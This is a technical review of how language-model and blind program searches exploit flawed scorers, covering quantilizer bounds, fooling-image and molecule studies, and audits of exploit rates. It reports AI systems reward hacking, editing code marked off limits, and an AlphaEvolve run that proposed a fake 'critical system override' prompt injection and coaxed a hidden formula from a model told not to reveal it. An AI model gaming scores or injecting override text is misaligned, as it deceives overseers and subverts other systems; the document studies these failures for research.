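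Later work showed that the result holds for a set of scoring functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the scores among the candidates in any way gives another function in the set. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, derived a formula for the number of such sets. With only eight candidates and two possible scores, it gives 511 out of about 10^77 possible sets. They also argue that realistic problems fail the condition because similar candidates tend to get similar scores, a pattern that shuffling destroys. When the candidates are programs, for example, renaming a variable in a scheduler shouldn't change its score.

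When the condition fails, one method can be better than another, but isn't guaranteed to be. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* calls this a "free appetizer". Wolpert and Macready explain that a method's performance depends on how well its choices match the distribution of problems, so structure in the problems favors a method only if its search reflects that structure.

The theorem also assumes that a search learns about f only by evaluating candidates. A language model can also learn from a task description, an error message or the scorer's code. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (Gallego, 2026) describes a search in which the model's prior knowledge helps it propose program structures, and its feedback includes compiler diagnostics as well as scores. Whether such information leads to exploits sooner depends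 on where scorers' flaws tend to lie, which the theorem does not specify.

### The formal case for the plausibility prior

People usually check a scorer against ordinary solutions, so its worst errors should mostly involve unusual ones. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which turns a similar idea into a guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% for a 0.1-quantilizer), in proportion to their base probabilities.

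Suppose each action also causes some nonnegative amount of harm that the score leaves out. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

1. The top fraction q has a total probability of q under the base distribution.
2. Restricting the choice to that fraction multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q and reduces the probability of everything else to zero. (An action on the boundary gets a smaller multiple.)
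3. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
4. Multiplying each action's probability by its hidden cost and adding up gives at most 1/q times the original expected cost.

This result applies to exploits if we set the hidden cost to 1 for an exploit and 0 for anything else. If the base proposer produces an exploit with probability p, a q-quantilizer then returns one with probability at most p/q. For example, if the base proposer produces one exploit in 10,000 programs, a 0.01-quantilizer returns one at most 1% of the time. The bound holds even if nobody knows which programs are exploits.

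Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any method with this guarantee. A method that raises any action's probability to more than 1/q times its original value violates the guarantee if all the hidden cost falls on that action. The best method within this limit raises the highest-scoring actions to 1/q times their original probability and drops the others, as a quantilizer does. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on these results, points out that a penalty for improbable actions doesn't give the same protection, because a method that maximizes score minus such a penalty still tends to settle on one action, whose hidden cost could be enormous.

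In Wahi's model with scorer A, a 0.2-quantilizer picks c 80% of the time, d 17.5% and e 2.5%. Its picks have an average true value of 0.79, higher than best-of-N achieves at any N.

Best-of-N can select a particular program only if at least one of the N draws produces it, so it selects that program with at most N times its probability in a single draw. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same bound, so either method selects an exploit with probability at most Np. But the quantilizer never picks from outside the top 1/N, while best-of-N does so about 37% of the time when N is large. Within the top 1/N, best-of-N favors the highest scores, where a scorer's worst errors may be.

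So an ordinary best-of-N search with a language model has some of this protection, provided the model rarely writes exploits. The protection weakens as N grows, because the bound rises in proportion to N. With an exploit rate of one in 10,000, the bound is 1% for 100 candidates and 80% for 8,000. The sampling baseline of Oved and colleagues uses 8,000 programs per task. At 10,000 candidates the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

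Quantilization also doesn't help when exploits are common under the prior. With Wahi's scorer B, half of the base proposer's outputs are the worthless a. Any quantilizer with q of 0.5 or less returns a every time, so the average true value falls from 0.31 to 0. The cost bound still holds, because it allows the probability of a to double from 50% to 100%.

*when to use quantilization* illustrates the assumption behind the guarantee with a teacher who may forget to penalize some mistakes, but shouldn't forget the ones the teacher often makes. In program search, the scorer's author should likewise have caught any shortcut the language model commonly produces. An author who tests a scorer on correct human programs may easily miss a shortcut that language models often take but people seldom do.

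The guarantee covers only hidden harms. If ordinary actions have large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. The essay shows that when hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, imitating the base distribution is the only strategy that keeps any guarantee. When hidden harms have a known limit, picking the highest-scoring action can be better.

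MIRI lists another weakness: quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and program search is a kind of repeated game. Suppose a search runs three rounds, keeps the best of ten candidates each time, and builds the next round from the winner. Each round can make a particular step up to ten times as likely, so a chain of three steps can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it would be without selection. The search scores only 30 candidates in total, and picking the best of 30 in a single round could make a program at most 30 times as likely.

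### When the proposer sees earlier scores

When earlier results influence later proposals, the exploit rate changes from step to step. Let pₖ be the exploit rate at step k, given no exploit in earlier steps. The chance of N steps without an exploit is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

A late rise in the rate can dominate this product. At a constant rate of 0.001 per step, a search of 150 steps has a 14% chance of finding an exploit. If the rate rises to 0.05 for the last 50 steps, the chance is 93%. The rate measured at the start of a search may therefore be a poor predictor of whether the search will find an exploit.

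A scheduler that loses a few jobs by accident often finishes sooner and so scores higher. The search then uses it as a parent, and its descendants need only lose more jobs to score higher still.

How much a proposer's prior helps depends on whether partial exploits raise the score. Suppose an exploit needs three steps in a fixed order, and a random edit has a 1% chance of making the next step. If the score rises after each step and the search keeps every gain, random edits need about 300 attempts. If the score rises only when all three steps are in place, and the search discards everything that doesn't improve the score, a single proposal must contain all three steps, which takes about a million attempts.

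Suppose a language model writes the complete exploit once in 1,000 replies. If partial exploits don't raise the score, as with the counterfeit list that reports a length of 100 while yielding one job, the model is 1,000 times faster than random edits. If each step toward the exploit raises the score, as with the scheduler that gradually loses jobs, random edits are about three times faster, unless the model also builds on partial exploits.

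*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) describes stepping stones in general terms. Local search, which moves between neighboring candidates, can outperform sampling that ignores neighbors when neighbors tend to have similar scores. This advantage requires no understanding of the task, so a proposer that makes random edits benefits as much as any other.

A search can also miss a stepping stone because one number in it is wrong. In Gallego's experiments, a language model wrote policies for a game in which players must share the work of cleaning a river. One policy scored −0.10 with the constants the model had guessed, the worst of the untuned proposals. After a numerical optimizer adjusted those constants, it scored 0.582, the best of all. The search without tuning discarded it and ended at 0.480. This was a legitimate improvement on the task, but an exploit with the right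 structure and a badly chosen threshold could fail in the same way. A numerical optimizer could then correct the threshold without any knowledge of the task, so a language model combined with blind numerical search might find some exploits sooner than either would alone.

**Selection makes full exploits more likely by spreading partial ones.** Suppose an ordinary parent program leads to a full exploit in one of 1,000 proposals, while a parent that already contains a partial exploit leads to one in five. If 10% of prompts include the partial exploit, about 2% of proposals produce a full one. Once descendants of the partial exploit fill the pool of parents, the rate rises to 20% without the proposer learning anything.

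Sampling many candidates also amplifies small changes in the proposer. Wahi notes that changing a prompt can make an exploit more common before selection acts on it. If a new prompt raises the exploit rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the chance of an exploit among 100 candidates rises from 9.5% to 63%. The best-of-N bound still holds, but relative to the proposer with the new prompt, which may already be far from the original.

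A model that compares a high-scoring program with its competitors might notice that the program returns fewer jobs, infer that the scorer never counts jobs, and write the one-job scheduler in its next reply. Random edits to the same parent aren't guided by that inference, so they would usually have to remove jobs a few at a time, with selection keeping each gain. However, an edit that happens to stop the main loop early could also produce the one-job scheduler in a single step.

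*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) gives a lower bound on the information needed to identify the best of several equally likely options, which grows with the logarithm of their number. Picking the right flaw out of 1,024 possibilities with 90% reliability takes at least 8 bits. A pass/fail test supplies at most one bit per trial, so this takes at least eight trials, and usually more because most trials supply less. Trying the 1,024 flaws one by one would take about 500 trials on average. If general knowledge of scorers narrows the list to 16 equally likely flaws, the minimum falls to 2.6 bits, or three trials.

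These are minimums, and a language model may extract much less from the scores it sees. Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *SemanticOpt* that even the best language models of the time struggled to reliably solve black-box optimization problems, where a method learns mainly from the scores of its trials. They fine-tuned models on records of a standard statistical optimizer, with a description of each problem added. The system beat both classical optimizers and other language-model methods on average when it had relevant background information. This suggests that a model is more likely to jump to an exploit when it sees the high-scoring program or an explanation of its score than when it sees only numbers.

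Feedback can also lower the exploit rate. A language model that detects missing jobs may treat the omission as a bug and restore them, which random edits would do only by chance. Progress on the real task has a similar effect for any proposer, because it raises the score that a partial exploit has to beat. A scheduler that loses a few jobs and scores 3,000 would replace the standard method in the earlier example, which scored 2,725, but not that run's winning program, which scored 4,348. A proposer that improves quickly on the real task may therefore outscore some partial exploits before the search finds them, so the search would not build on them.

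## Do priors over plausible candidates keep a search away from scorer flaws?

A plausibility prior keeps a search away from a scorer's flaws only if those flaws lie among unusual candidates. Researchers have tested this more directly on images and molecules than on programs, because in those fields they have run searches with and without a learned prior against the same or similar scorers.

### Flaws that blind search finds easily

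*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about evolutionary searches, most of them blind. Many of the stories involve a flaw in a test or simulator.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. Researchers tried it on a broken sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. Random edits can reach this exploit easily because skipping the sort takes far fewer coordinated changes than fixing it.

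In another case, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. The simulator's force calculation had a flaw that could make a number too large to store roll over to zero, so an enormous force could count as no force. Many extreme settings would presumably trigger this overflow, which would make the exploit easy for random variation to find.

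In the third story, a search could reach the flaw more gradually. A simulator for soft robots saved computing time by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots with very few cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out with a force that moved them along. Random variation can remove cells a few at a time, and selection could keep each removal that made the robot faster.

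Random edits can produce some exploits that look like deliberate tampering. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in a text file. With a single destructive action, one candidate deleted the target files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all the other candidates.

Lehman and colleagues explain that experts often don't penalize solutions they would consider ridiculous. One search designed an optical system with a lens over 20 meters thick, and another found a low-energy arrangement of carbon by putting all the atoms at the same point. A proposer trained on real lenses would rarely suggest one that thick, so these cases support the view that a prior over plausible candidates keeps a search away from scorer flaws.

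At least one anecdote suggests that priors could lead a search toward a scorer flaw. In an experiment on learning, simulated agents had to find out which objects were food and which were poison, but the researchers had accidentally presented the two in strict alternation. The winning networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. A proposer that knew how people set up experiments might have tried that pattern early.

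These stories can't show how often blind search finds flaws, because the organizers picked them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They also don't show what a better-informed proposer would have done with the same scorers.

### Images: a weak prior made the flaw easier to find

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) compared two blind searches on the same scorer, AlexNet, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A picture's score was the network's confidence that the picture belonged to a given class.

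The two searches differed in how they represented a picture. The first used a direct encoding, with three numbers for every pixel. It started from random noise and changed each number independently. The second used a pattern encoding, evolving small networks that computed each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. People had already used the pattern encoding on a website to breed recognizable pictures by selecting the ones they liked, so Nguyen and colleagues hoped it would produce them here too.

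The pattern encoding produced unrecognizable pictures that the network labeled with high confidence, and did so faster than the direct encoding. After 5,000 generations, the network's median confidence in the pattern encoding's pictures was 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs. The median for the direct encoding was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it still produced pictures for 45 classes that the network labeled with at least 99% confidence. To people, most of the pictures looked like static or abstract patterns.

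The pattern encoding acts as a weak prior that favors regular pictures, which can contain the features the classifier uses to tell classes apart. A picture with the blue of water and the orange of a starfish could score as a starfish without having its shape. The encoding therefore moved the search toward pictures the scorer rewarded, but not toward real photographs. The size of the advantage depended on the scorer. On a simpler network that classified handwritten digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations.

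Nguyen and colleagues then tried to repair the scorer by retraining it with 9,000 of the fooling pictures as an extra class. New searches with the pattern encoding reached a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the breeding website into the extra class. It had learned to detect the encoding's style, so the repair might work much less well against a proposer with a different style. For the digit network, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help.

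Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a much stronger prior. Instead of searching over pixels, they searched over short numerical codes that a generator network turns into realistic images, so the search could produce only images the generator could make. With a minor variant of AlexNet as the scorer, the search produced recognizable images of the intended classes, some almost lifelike.

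This search used gradients to calculate which small change to the code would raise the score, whereas the 2014 searches made random changes. Gradients alone don't explain the better images, because the 2014 experiments also included a gradient search directly on pixels, which reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognizable pictures.

The generator gave limited protection against scorer flaws. It had learned to reconstruct images from the internal features of the same classifier that served as the scorer. When Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it with classifiers of a different design, image quality fell, though those networks were also deeper, which might explain the drop. They had also chosen the search settings that gave the best-looking images. They couldn't have used the score to make that choice, because they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated the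 classifier and how recognizable it was.

### Realistic candidates and reliable scores

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, developed a way to combine a prior with a learned scorer when designing proteins. Let p(x) be the prior probability of candidate x, and let P(S | x) be the probability, according to the scorer, that x meets the design target S. The method aims to sample candidates from

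p(x | S) = P(S | x) · p(x) / P(S).

Suppose exploits have a total prior probability of 0.0001 and always meet the target according to the scorer. Good ordinary candidates have a total prior probability of 0.05 and meet it a fifth of the time, and nothing else meets it. A sample from the prior is then an exploit that meets the target with probability 0.0001, and a good ordinary candidate that meets it with probability 0.01. About 1% of the samples that meet the target are therefore exploits, however many samples the search draws. If P(S) is the prior probability of meeting the target, selecting for success makes no candidate more than 1/P(S) times as likely as it was under the prior. A quantilizer gives the same form of guarantee.

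In a toy example, Brookes and colleagues trained a scorer on data from only half the range of possible candidates. The candidate with the highest predicted score had a lower true value than the most probable candidate under p(x | S).

They point out that the prior can represent either where the scorer is likely to be accurate or which candidates are realistic. Their method mainly does the first, by learning p(x) from the scorer's training examples. A language model's plausibility prior represents only which candidates are realistic, so an ordinary-looking program can still fall in a region where the scorer is wrong.

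### Molecules: was the search or the data at fault?

In computational drug design, a search often proposes molecules, and a classifier trained on laboratory results predicts whether each will act on a target protein. Synthesizing and testing every proposal would be too expensive, so researchers need another way to detect inflated predictions. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) used control scores in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*.

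1. They split the laboratory data into two parts with the same proportion of active molecules.
2. They trained a classifier on the first part and used its score to guide the search.
3. They trained another classifier on the same part with a different random seed. Its output is the model control score.
4. They trained one more classifier on the other part of the data. Its output is the data control score.
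5. They ran the search and tracked all three scores.

An active molecule should score well on all three classifiers. If only the first score rises, the search may be exploiting a quirk of one classifier or of its training data. Control scores can't detect a flaw that all three classifiers share.

Renz and colleagues found that the control scores fell well behind the score that guided the search, and sometimes decreased while it rose. They concluded that the searches were exploiting biases in the scoring model.

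Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, blame the classifiers and their data for the failures. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training, compared the three scores on those, and found that the classifiers disagreed even without any search. For one target protein, EGFR, the molecules that the first classifier scored highest got 0.5 to 0.6 from it but less than 0.2 from the data control. The original datasets had between 667 and 842 molecules each, of which only 40 to 140 were active.

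Langevin and colleagues then calculated the control scores they would expect at each stage of a search if the classifiers disagreed only as much as they did on the untouched molecules. The observed control scores stayed within the expected range. This test is lenient because it compares the average scores of whole runs with a range wide enough to contain 95% of individual molecules. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the searches might still have exploited biases.

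They also built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. For one, they split pairs of similar molecules between the two parts of the data. For the other, they changed the classifiers' settings to reduce the fitting of accidental patterns. The gap between the scores almost disappeared. But they had also started these searches from the set-aside molecules instead of a random sample from ChEMBL, a large database of real molecules. This put the starting points closer to the scorers' training data, which may have contributed to the improvement.

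The two explanations are compatible. Small datasets gave each classifier its own errors, and a search that selects on one classifier favors the molecules it overrates, much as in the optimizer's curse. The original gap therefore doesn't show that the searches did anything more than select on a noisy score.

*Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (Gendreau, Turk and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a good classifier isn't enough to keep a search away from scorer flaws. In the experiment, a neural network simulated the laboratory and gave every molecule a true value. Gendreau and colleagues trained predictors on a small sample of these values and ran searches against the predictors. Even when a predictor did very well on the usual accuracy measures, the final selection contained many molecules that failed in the simulated laboratory.

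### Did generators trained on real molecules do better?

The control-score experiments used three kinds of search. A graph genetic algorithm made random changes to molecules and recombined them. An LSTM, a small neural network that writes molecules as text, learned from existing molecules and then repeatedly from its own best outputs. A swarm search moved through numerical codes that another network had learned for molecules. The gap between the guiding score and the control scores appeared with all three kinds of search, so learning from real molecules didn't prevent it.

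GuacaMol, a benchmark with 20 molecular design tasks, provides better evidence for the prior. Its scores leave out much of what chemists want, such as stability, so it has separate filters for undesirable structures. The table shows each method's total score out of 20 and the share of its top 100 molecules per task that passed the filters.

| Method | Total score | Passed the filters |
|---|---|---|
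| Best molecules already in the database | 12.1 | 77% |
| LSTM trained on real molecules | 17.3 | 77% |
| Graph genetic algorithm | 18.0 | 40% |
| Genetic algorithm on text strings | 14.4 | 36% |

The LSTM scored nearly as high as the graph genetic algorithm, and almost twice as many of its molecules passed the filters. The genetic algorithm on text strings had a lower score and also a low pass rate, so high scores alone don't explain the poor molecules. The filters are only another automatic check, but the search did not use them, and on this measure the prior clearly helped.

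That advantage isn't guaranteed. In the two tasks where Langevin and colleagues had made the control scores agree, the LSTM still generated molecules that were useless as drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. It had learned from the small set-aside sample instead of a large database, which probably gave it a much weaker prior. Training it on its own highest-scoring molecules could also have moved it further from real ones.

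Another approach is to add the missing requirement to the score. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) tested an LSTM and two genetic algorithms on 14 objectives, and added a rough estimate of how easy each molecule would be to make. This increased the share of top candidates that chemists could plausibly synthesize. Changing the score this way corrects one known omission, whereas a learned prior may account for several requirements that nobody has listed.

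A prior gives no protection when the exploit is a realistic molecule. GuacaMol also tests whether a generator can produce new molecules that resemble known ones. Renz and colleagues beat every model except an LSTM on this test by making tiny changes to molecules from the training set, because the benchmark counted near-copies as new. A proposer that stays close to real molecules would find this flaw sooner than one that makes strange ones.

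### Language models that stay close to the parent program

There is less direct evidence on language-model proposers. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), is a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues and presents 26 stories from across machine learning. They argue that training models on internet-scale data hasn't removed these failures and can "supercharge" them. These stories show that an informed system can exploit a flawed score, but not whether it does so sooner than random edits would.

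Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, measured how far language models move from the solutions they are asked to improve. They ran 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and rules for packing items into bins. Each run lasted 30 generations with 10 proposals per generation, and the study covered about 72,000 candidates. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and smaller open models, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

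The researchers measured how far each proposal was from the parent solutions in the prompt, using a measure suited to the task. For routes, they compared which cities were directly connected. For prompts, they compared numerical representations of the texts' meaning, and for equations and packing rules, they compared outputs on a fixed set of inputs. They also recorded how often a proposal scored higher than its parents.

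Models whose proposals stayed closer to their parents tended to finish with better scores. Among models with similar ability to solve the task without a search, an average distance from the parents one standard deviation larger was associated with a final score about 0.33 standard deviations lower. That difference shrank to 0.02 standard deviations when Zhang and colleagues controlled for how often proposals improved on their parents. Small steps seem to help mainly because they are more likely to be improvements.

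They also replaced some of a strong model's proposals with proposals from a model that improved on the parent less often. On the route and packing tasks, final scores fell steadily as the share of replacements grew. Swapping the model changes more than the step size, so this doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to the parent.

A model that stays close to parent solutions can still exploit a flawed scorer. If it reliably makes small improvements, it could be just as reliable at improving an exploit, such as a scheduler that drops a few more jobs each time. The study measured improvement by the score alone, and on the route tasks the score came directly from the length of a valid route, which left little room for an exploit. The study also had no proposer that made random edits, so it doesn't show that language models stay closer to parent solutions than blind search does.

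The result also depends on how one measures distance. An edit that stops a scheduler's main loop after the first job can greatly change the schedule while changing very little code. On the data-transfer task, an honest program and one that misstates only the cost would be almost no distance apart, whether one compares their code or their deliveries.

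## How often do language-model program searches end in an exploit?

Few research teams have counted how many of their searches ended in an exploit. The most useful count, by Oved and colleagues, covers the scheduling benchmark from the earlier examples and four other tasks. They were comparing how many tokens different searches used, and they checked whether the winning programs had done their tasks because a flawed winner would have spoiled the comparison.

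### An audit of 600 runs

The study used three search systems. OpenEvolve keeps separate populations of programs plus an archive, EvoX also evolves its rule for choosing parents, and AdaEvolve is an adaptive variant. Each system made 40 independent runs on each of the five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. The same model, gpt-5-mini, wrote all the programs.

On the scheduling task, Oved and colleagues reran the winning programs and counted the jobs in each schedule, which the official check never does. They made similar checks on the other tasks. The table shows how many runs had a best program that failed these checks.

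| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs with such a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with jobs missing | 3 of 120 |
| PRISM (serving requests to language models) | Programs that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (data transfer) | Plans that delivered nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast (data transfer) | Plans that misstated their cost | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles into a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
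| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Oved and colleagues had already described the scheduling programs in *Evolution or Illusion?*. Two AdaEvolve runs produced the one-job schedules from the earlier example, which placed only 3 of 300 jobs across three workloads. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 of the 100 jobs in the third. EvoX's winning programs all placed every job. These counts of two, one and zero runs out of 40 are too close to show that one system is more prone to the exploit than another.

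PRISM had the most exploits, probably because of its scoring formula. The score is the share of requests served, which is at most 1, plus the reciprocal of a load figure, and good programs score about 26. A program that rejects nearly every request loses less than one point and can gain more than that from the lighter load. The search logs recorded the share of requests served, so Oved and colleagues could filter these programs out. Without the filter, the best result from 40 runs would have been one of these programs under all three search systems.

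An exploit won about 5% of the audited runs, but this average over all the tasks isn't very informative because PRISM supplied 22 of the 29 cases. Zero cases in 120 runs would normally be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The two geometry tasks give a better reason to expect zero, because their scorers check the output themselves. The Heilbronn scorer, for example, rejects any answer that doesn't place every point inside the triangle.

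Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with another model, gemini-2.5-flash. All 118 of the scheduling winners they checked placed every job. This doesn't show that gemini-2.5-flash avoids the exploit, because even if the three cases had been equally likely to occur with either model, all three would have come from gpt-5-mini about 13% of the time. Three Cloudcast winners from gemini-2.5-flash misstated their cost, compared with two from gpt-5-mini.

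### How many runs it takes to see the flaw

Two of 40 AdaEvolve runs found the one-job exploit, which suggests a chance of about 5% per run. At that rate, the chance of finding it at least once is 14% in three runs (1 − 0.95³) and 87% in forty. With only two cases, the true chance per run could be from under 1% to about 17%, so the chance in three runs could be from 2% to 43%. Papers in this field usually report one run per method and rarely more than three, so most of them would probably miss a flaw like this.

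The exploit can also distort an average without anyone noticing. AdaEvolve had the highest average score on the scheduling task, at 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting runs scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, and AdaEvolve's lead came entirely from the two runs that skipped the task.

Both runs seem to have found the exploit early. AdaEvolve reached its best expected score on this task in only 40 of the 200 iterations, so the exploit must have appeared by then. If it had been equally likely to appear at any iteration, the chance of both runs finding it in the first fifth would be only 4%. Perhaps the short programs at the start of a run are easier to cut down to a single job, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

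**Selection then filled the population with copies of the exploit.** In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs had different code but all used the same exploit, and more than a third of the run's candidates had the exploit's score. In all three affected runs, every program in the upper part of the archive used the exploit. Oved and colleagues found no valid program there to substitute, so they dropped those runs from the corrected comparison.

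Counting these copies as separate discoveries would inflate the exploit rate. The 120 scheduling runs made 24,000 proposals, and three runs ended in an exploit, which is about one discovery per 8,000 proposals. Counting every copy from the worst run alone would give about one exploit per 350 proposals. The first figure is better for comparing proposers, because selection would multiply an exploit whichever proposer found it.

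### Did the model find it without seeing scores?

Oved and colleagues don't report how many of the 8,000 programs in their sampling baseline were exploits, but their other figures show that none was a winning one. AdaEvolve's best score of 21,277 was 5.06 times the best score among the independent samples, so the best sample scored about 4,200. A program that scheduled one job per workload would have scored far more, so none of the samples can have done that.

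The corrected comparison supports this, because EvoX's advantage over the samples was 1.04 both before and after the audit. It would have grown if the audit had removed a high-scoring exploit from the samples. Some samples may still have dropped a few jobs and scored below 4,200.

This result fits the view that a plausibility prior protects the scorer, because the scheduling check was badly broken and a model that saw only the task description still produced no winning exploit in 8,000 attempts. The result is much weaker evidence that feedback from scores leads to exploits. AdaEvolve found the one-job schedule about once per 4,000 proposals, and at that rate 8,000 samples would include none about 14% of the time. At the combined rate for all three systems, they would include none about 37% of the time.

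### A thought experiment with a blind proposer

The study had no blind proposer, so this comparison is a thought experiment with invented rules. The blind proposer starts from the standard scheduler's complete schedule, which has a makespan of 366. It keeps a random share of the jobs, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and deletes the rest. If the makespan shrinks in proportion to the number of jobs, any schedule with less than 62% of the jobs has a makespan below 227, which beats the best complete schedule from the audited runs. The proposer would produce such a schedule 62% of the time, so it would need 1.6 proposals on average to find one.

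A more gradual version deletes one job at a time and keeps each deletion that raises the score. It has to delete about 114 of the 300 jobs to beat the best complete schedule, and a single run allows 200 proposals. In a real schedule many jobs run in parallel, so some deletions wouldn't change the makespan and the search would take longer.

On this flaw, a blind proposer could be thousands of times faster than gpt-5-mini, but its speed depends heavily on which edits its designer allowed. This one is fast only because its one kind of edit happens to match the flaw. A blind proposer that swaps two jobs would never find the exploit, since swapping never removes a job. Someone designing a search for good schedules would be more likely to choose swaps. A proposer that makes random edits to the program's code would probably fall in between, since only a few of those edits would make a loop stop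 early.

### A five-character slip

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit that random edits could plausibly have produced. A KV cache stores information about the text a language model has processed, and can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy determines which parts of the cache to discard. The team used OpenEvolve to search for better policies, and scored each one by how well a model handled long texts after most of its cache was discarded.

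In two of four runs of 500 iterations, the winning policy scored 95.6, nearly matching the model's 95.7 with its full cache. The policy was supposed to discard 88% of the cache but discarded nothing. The original code sorted the tokens by importance and kept the top k. The language model's edit left out the five-character expression that kept only the top k, so the function returned every token, and the scorer didn't check how many it returned. Once the team restored the expression, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.6 of the team's best policy that didn't exploit the flaw.

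The same omission appeared in a longer run. The best policy at iteration 1073 was legitimate and scored 90.7. At iteration 1264, a program that kept the whole cache scored 95.6 and replaced it, and the search did not retain the legitimate policy. This time the edit was in code that the starting file marked as off limits. OpenEvolve didn't enforce those marks, and its default prompt didn't mention them.

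Poudel and colleagues call both failures reward hacking. But the exploit needs no coordinated steps or knowledge of the scorer, so it doesn't belong with engineered exploits like the counterfeit list. It looks more like a mistake that selection then rewarded. A 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen made these edits, and the long run used it without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might make fewer such mistakes.

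A rough calculation suggests that understanding the code gave no advantage here. In these five runs, the omission became dominant three times in at most 3,264 iterations, or about once per thousand. A blind editor that deleted one random expression per try from a program containing 300 would remove this particular expression once every 300 tries on average. The figure of 300 is made up, but the program would need more than a thousand expressions for the blind editor to be slower than the language model.

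### Exploits that need a plan

Random edits would have far more trouble producing the counterfeit list that a mathematician described to Bäuerle and colleagues, because it scores nothing until every part is in place. The team interviewed 11 mathematicians, who had created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. The team calls exploits a frequent failure, and one user said that a search that seemed to be going well was often cheating. But the team gives no count, so the counterfeit list is evidence that a language model can build an engineered exploit, but doesn't show how often this happens.

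Georgiev and colleagues recorded another engineered exploit in more detail. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that solved a logic puzzle by questioning three guards. One always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about a particular door. The program could ask two yes/no questions before opening one of three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

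Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy that should have earned $110 every time. The strategy earned only $83 on average, because the cheap models made mistakes on questions such as "If I were to ask you whether P is true, would you say yes?"

1. Clearer wording of the same question raised the average to $93 and then $94.
2. A question that told the guard to answer as if it were the truthful one earned $98.
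3. A false claim that a system error required truthful answers earned $103.
4. A longer message, which announced a "critical system override" and suspended the guard's personality, earned the full $110.

The model wrote in its notes that the guards were the bottleneck and proposed prompt injection, writing text that makes another model ignore its instructions. This is the clearest case in these studies of a proposer using knowledge of how scorers fail, since random changes to the wording would almost never produce a coherent fake override message. The average prize also rose at each stage, so feedback mattered too.

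In a related experiment, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could pay to evaluate it at a point or to ask a simple question of a cheap language model, which had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. The programs began phrasing their questions so that the model sometimes repeated the formula in its answer. After that, the best programs just got faster at extracting the formula this way.

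### Which layer finds the flaw?

AlphaEvolve often combines a language model with a search that is largely blind. In the search mode that Georgiev and colleagues describe, the model writes a program that looks for a mathematical construction, such as an arrangement of points, instead of writing the construction itself.

1. The language model writes a search program.
2. AlphaEvolve gives this program the best construction so far and a fixed time limit, for example 100 seconds.
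3. The program makes changes to the construction and tests each result, and may go through millions of constructions before time runs out.
4. The program's score is the score of the best construction it found.
5. The usual loop of selection and rewriting continues with these search programs.

The outer layer uses the model's knowledge of mathematics and code. The inner layer may use a clever method that the model chose, but while it runs, it usually just tries changes and keeps those that raise the score. Either layer can find a flaw in the scorer. If the inner layer finds one, the number of tries depends heavily on whether we count programs or constructions. For example, if each program tests a million constructions and the 50th program finds a flaw, the search took 50 model proposals but 50 million tested constructions.

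Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up. They don't say how many runs this affected. They also don't say which layer was responsible, though some of their examples suggest an answer.

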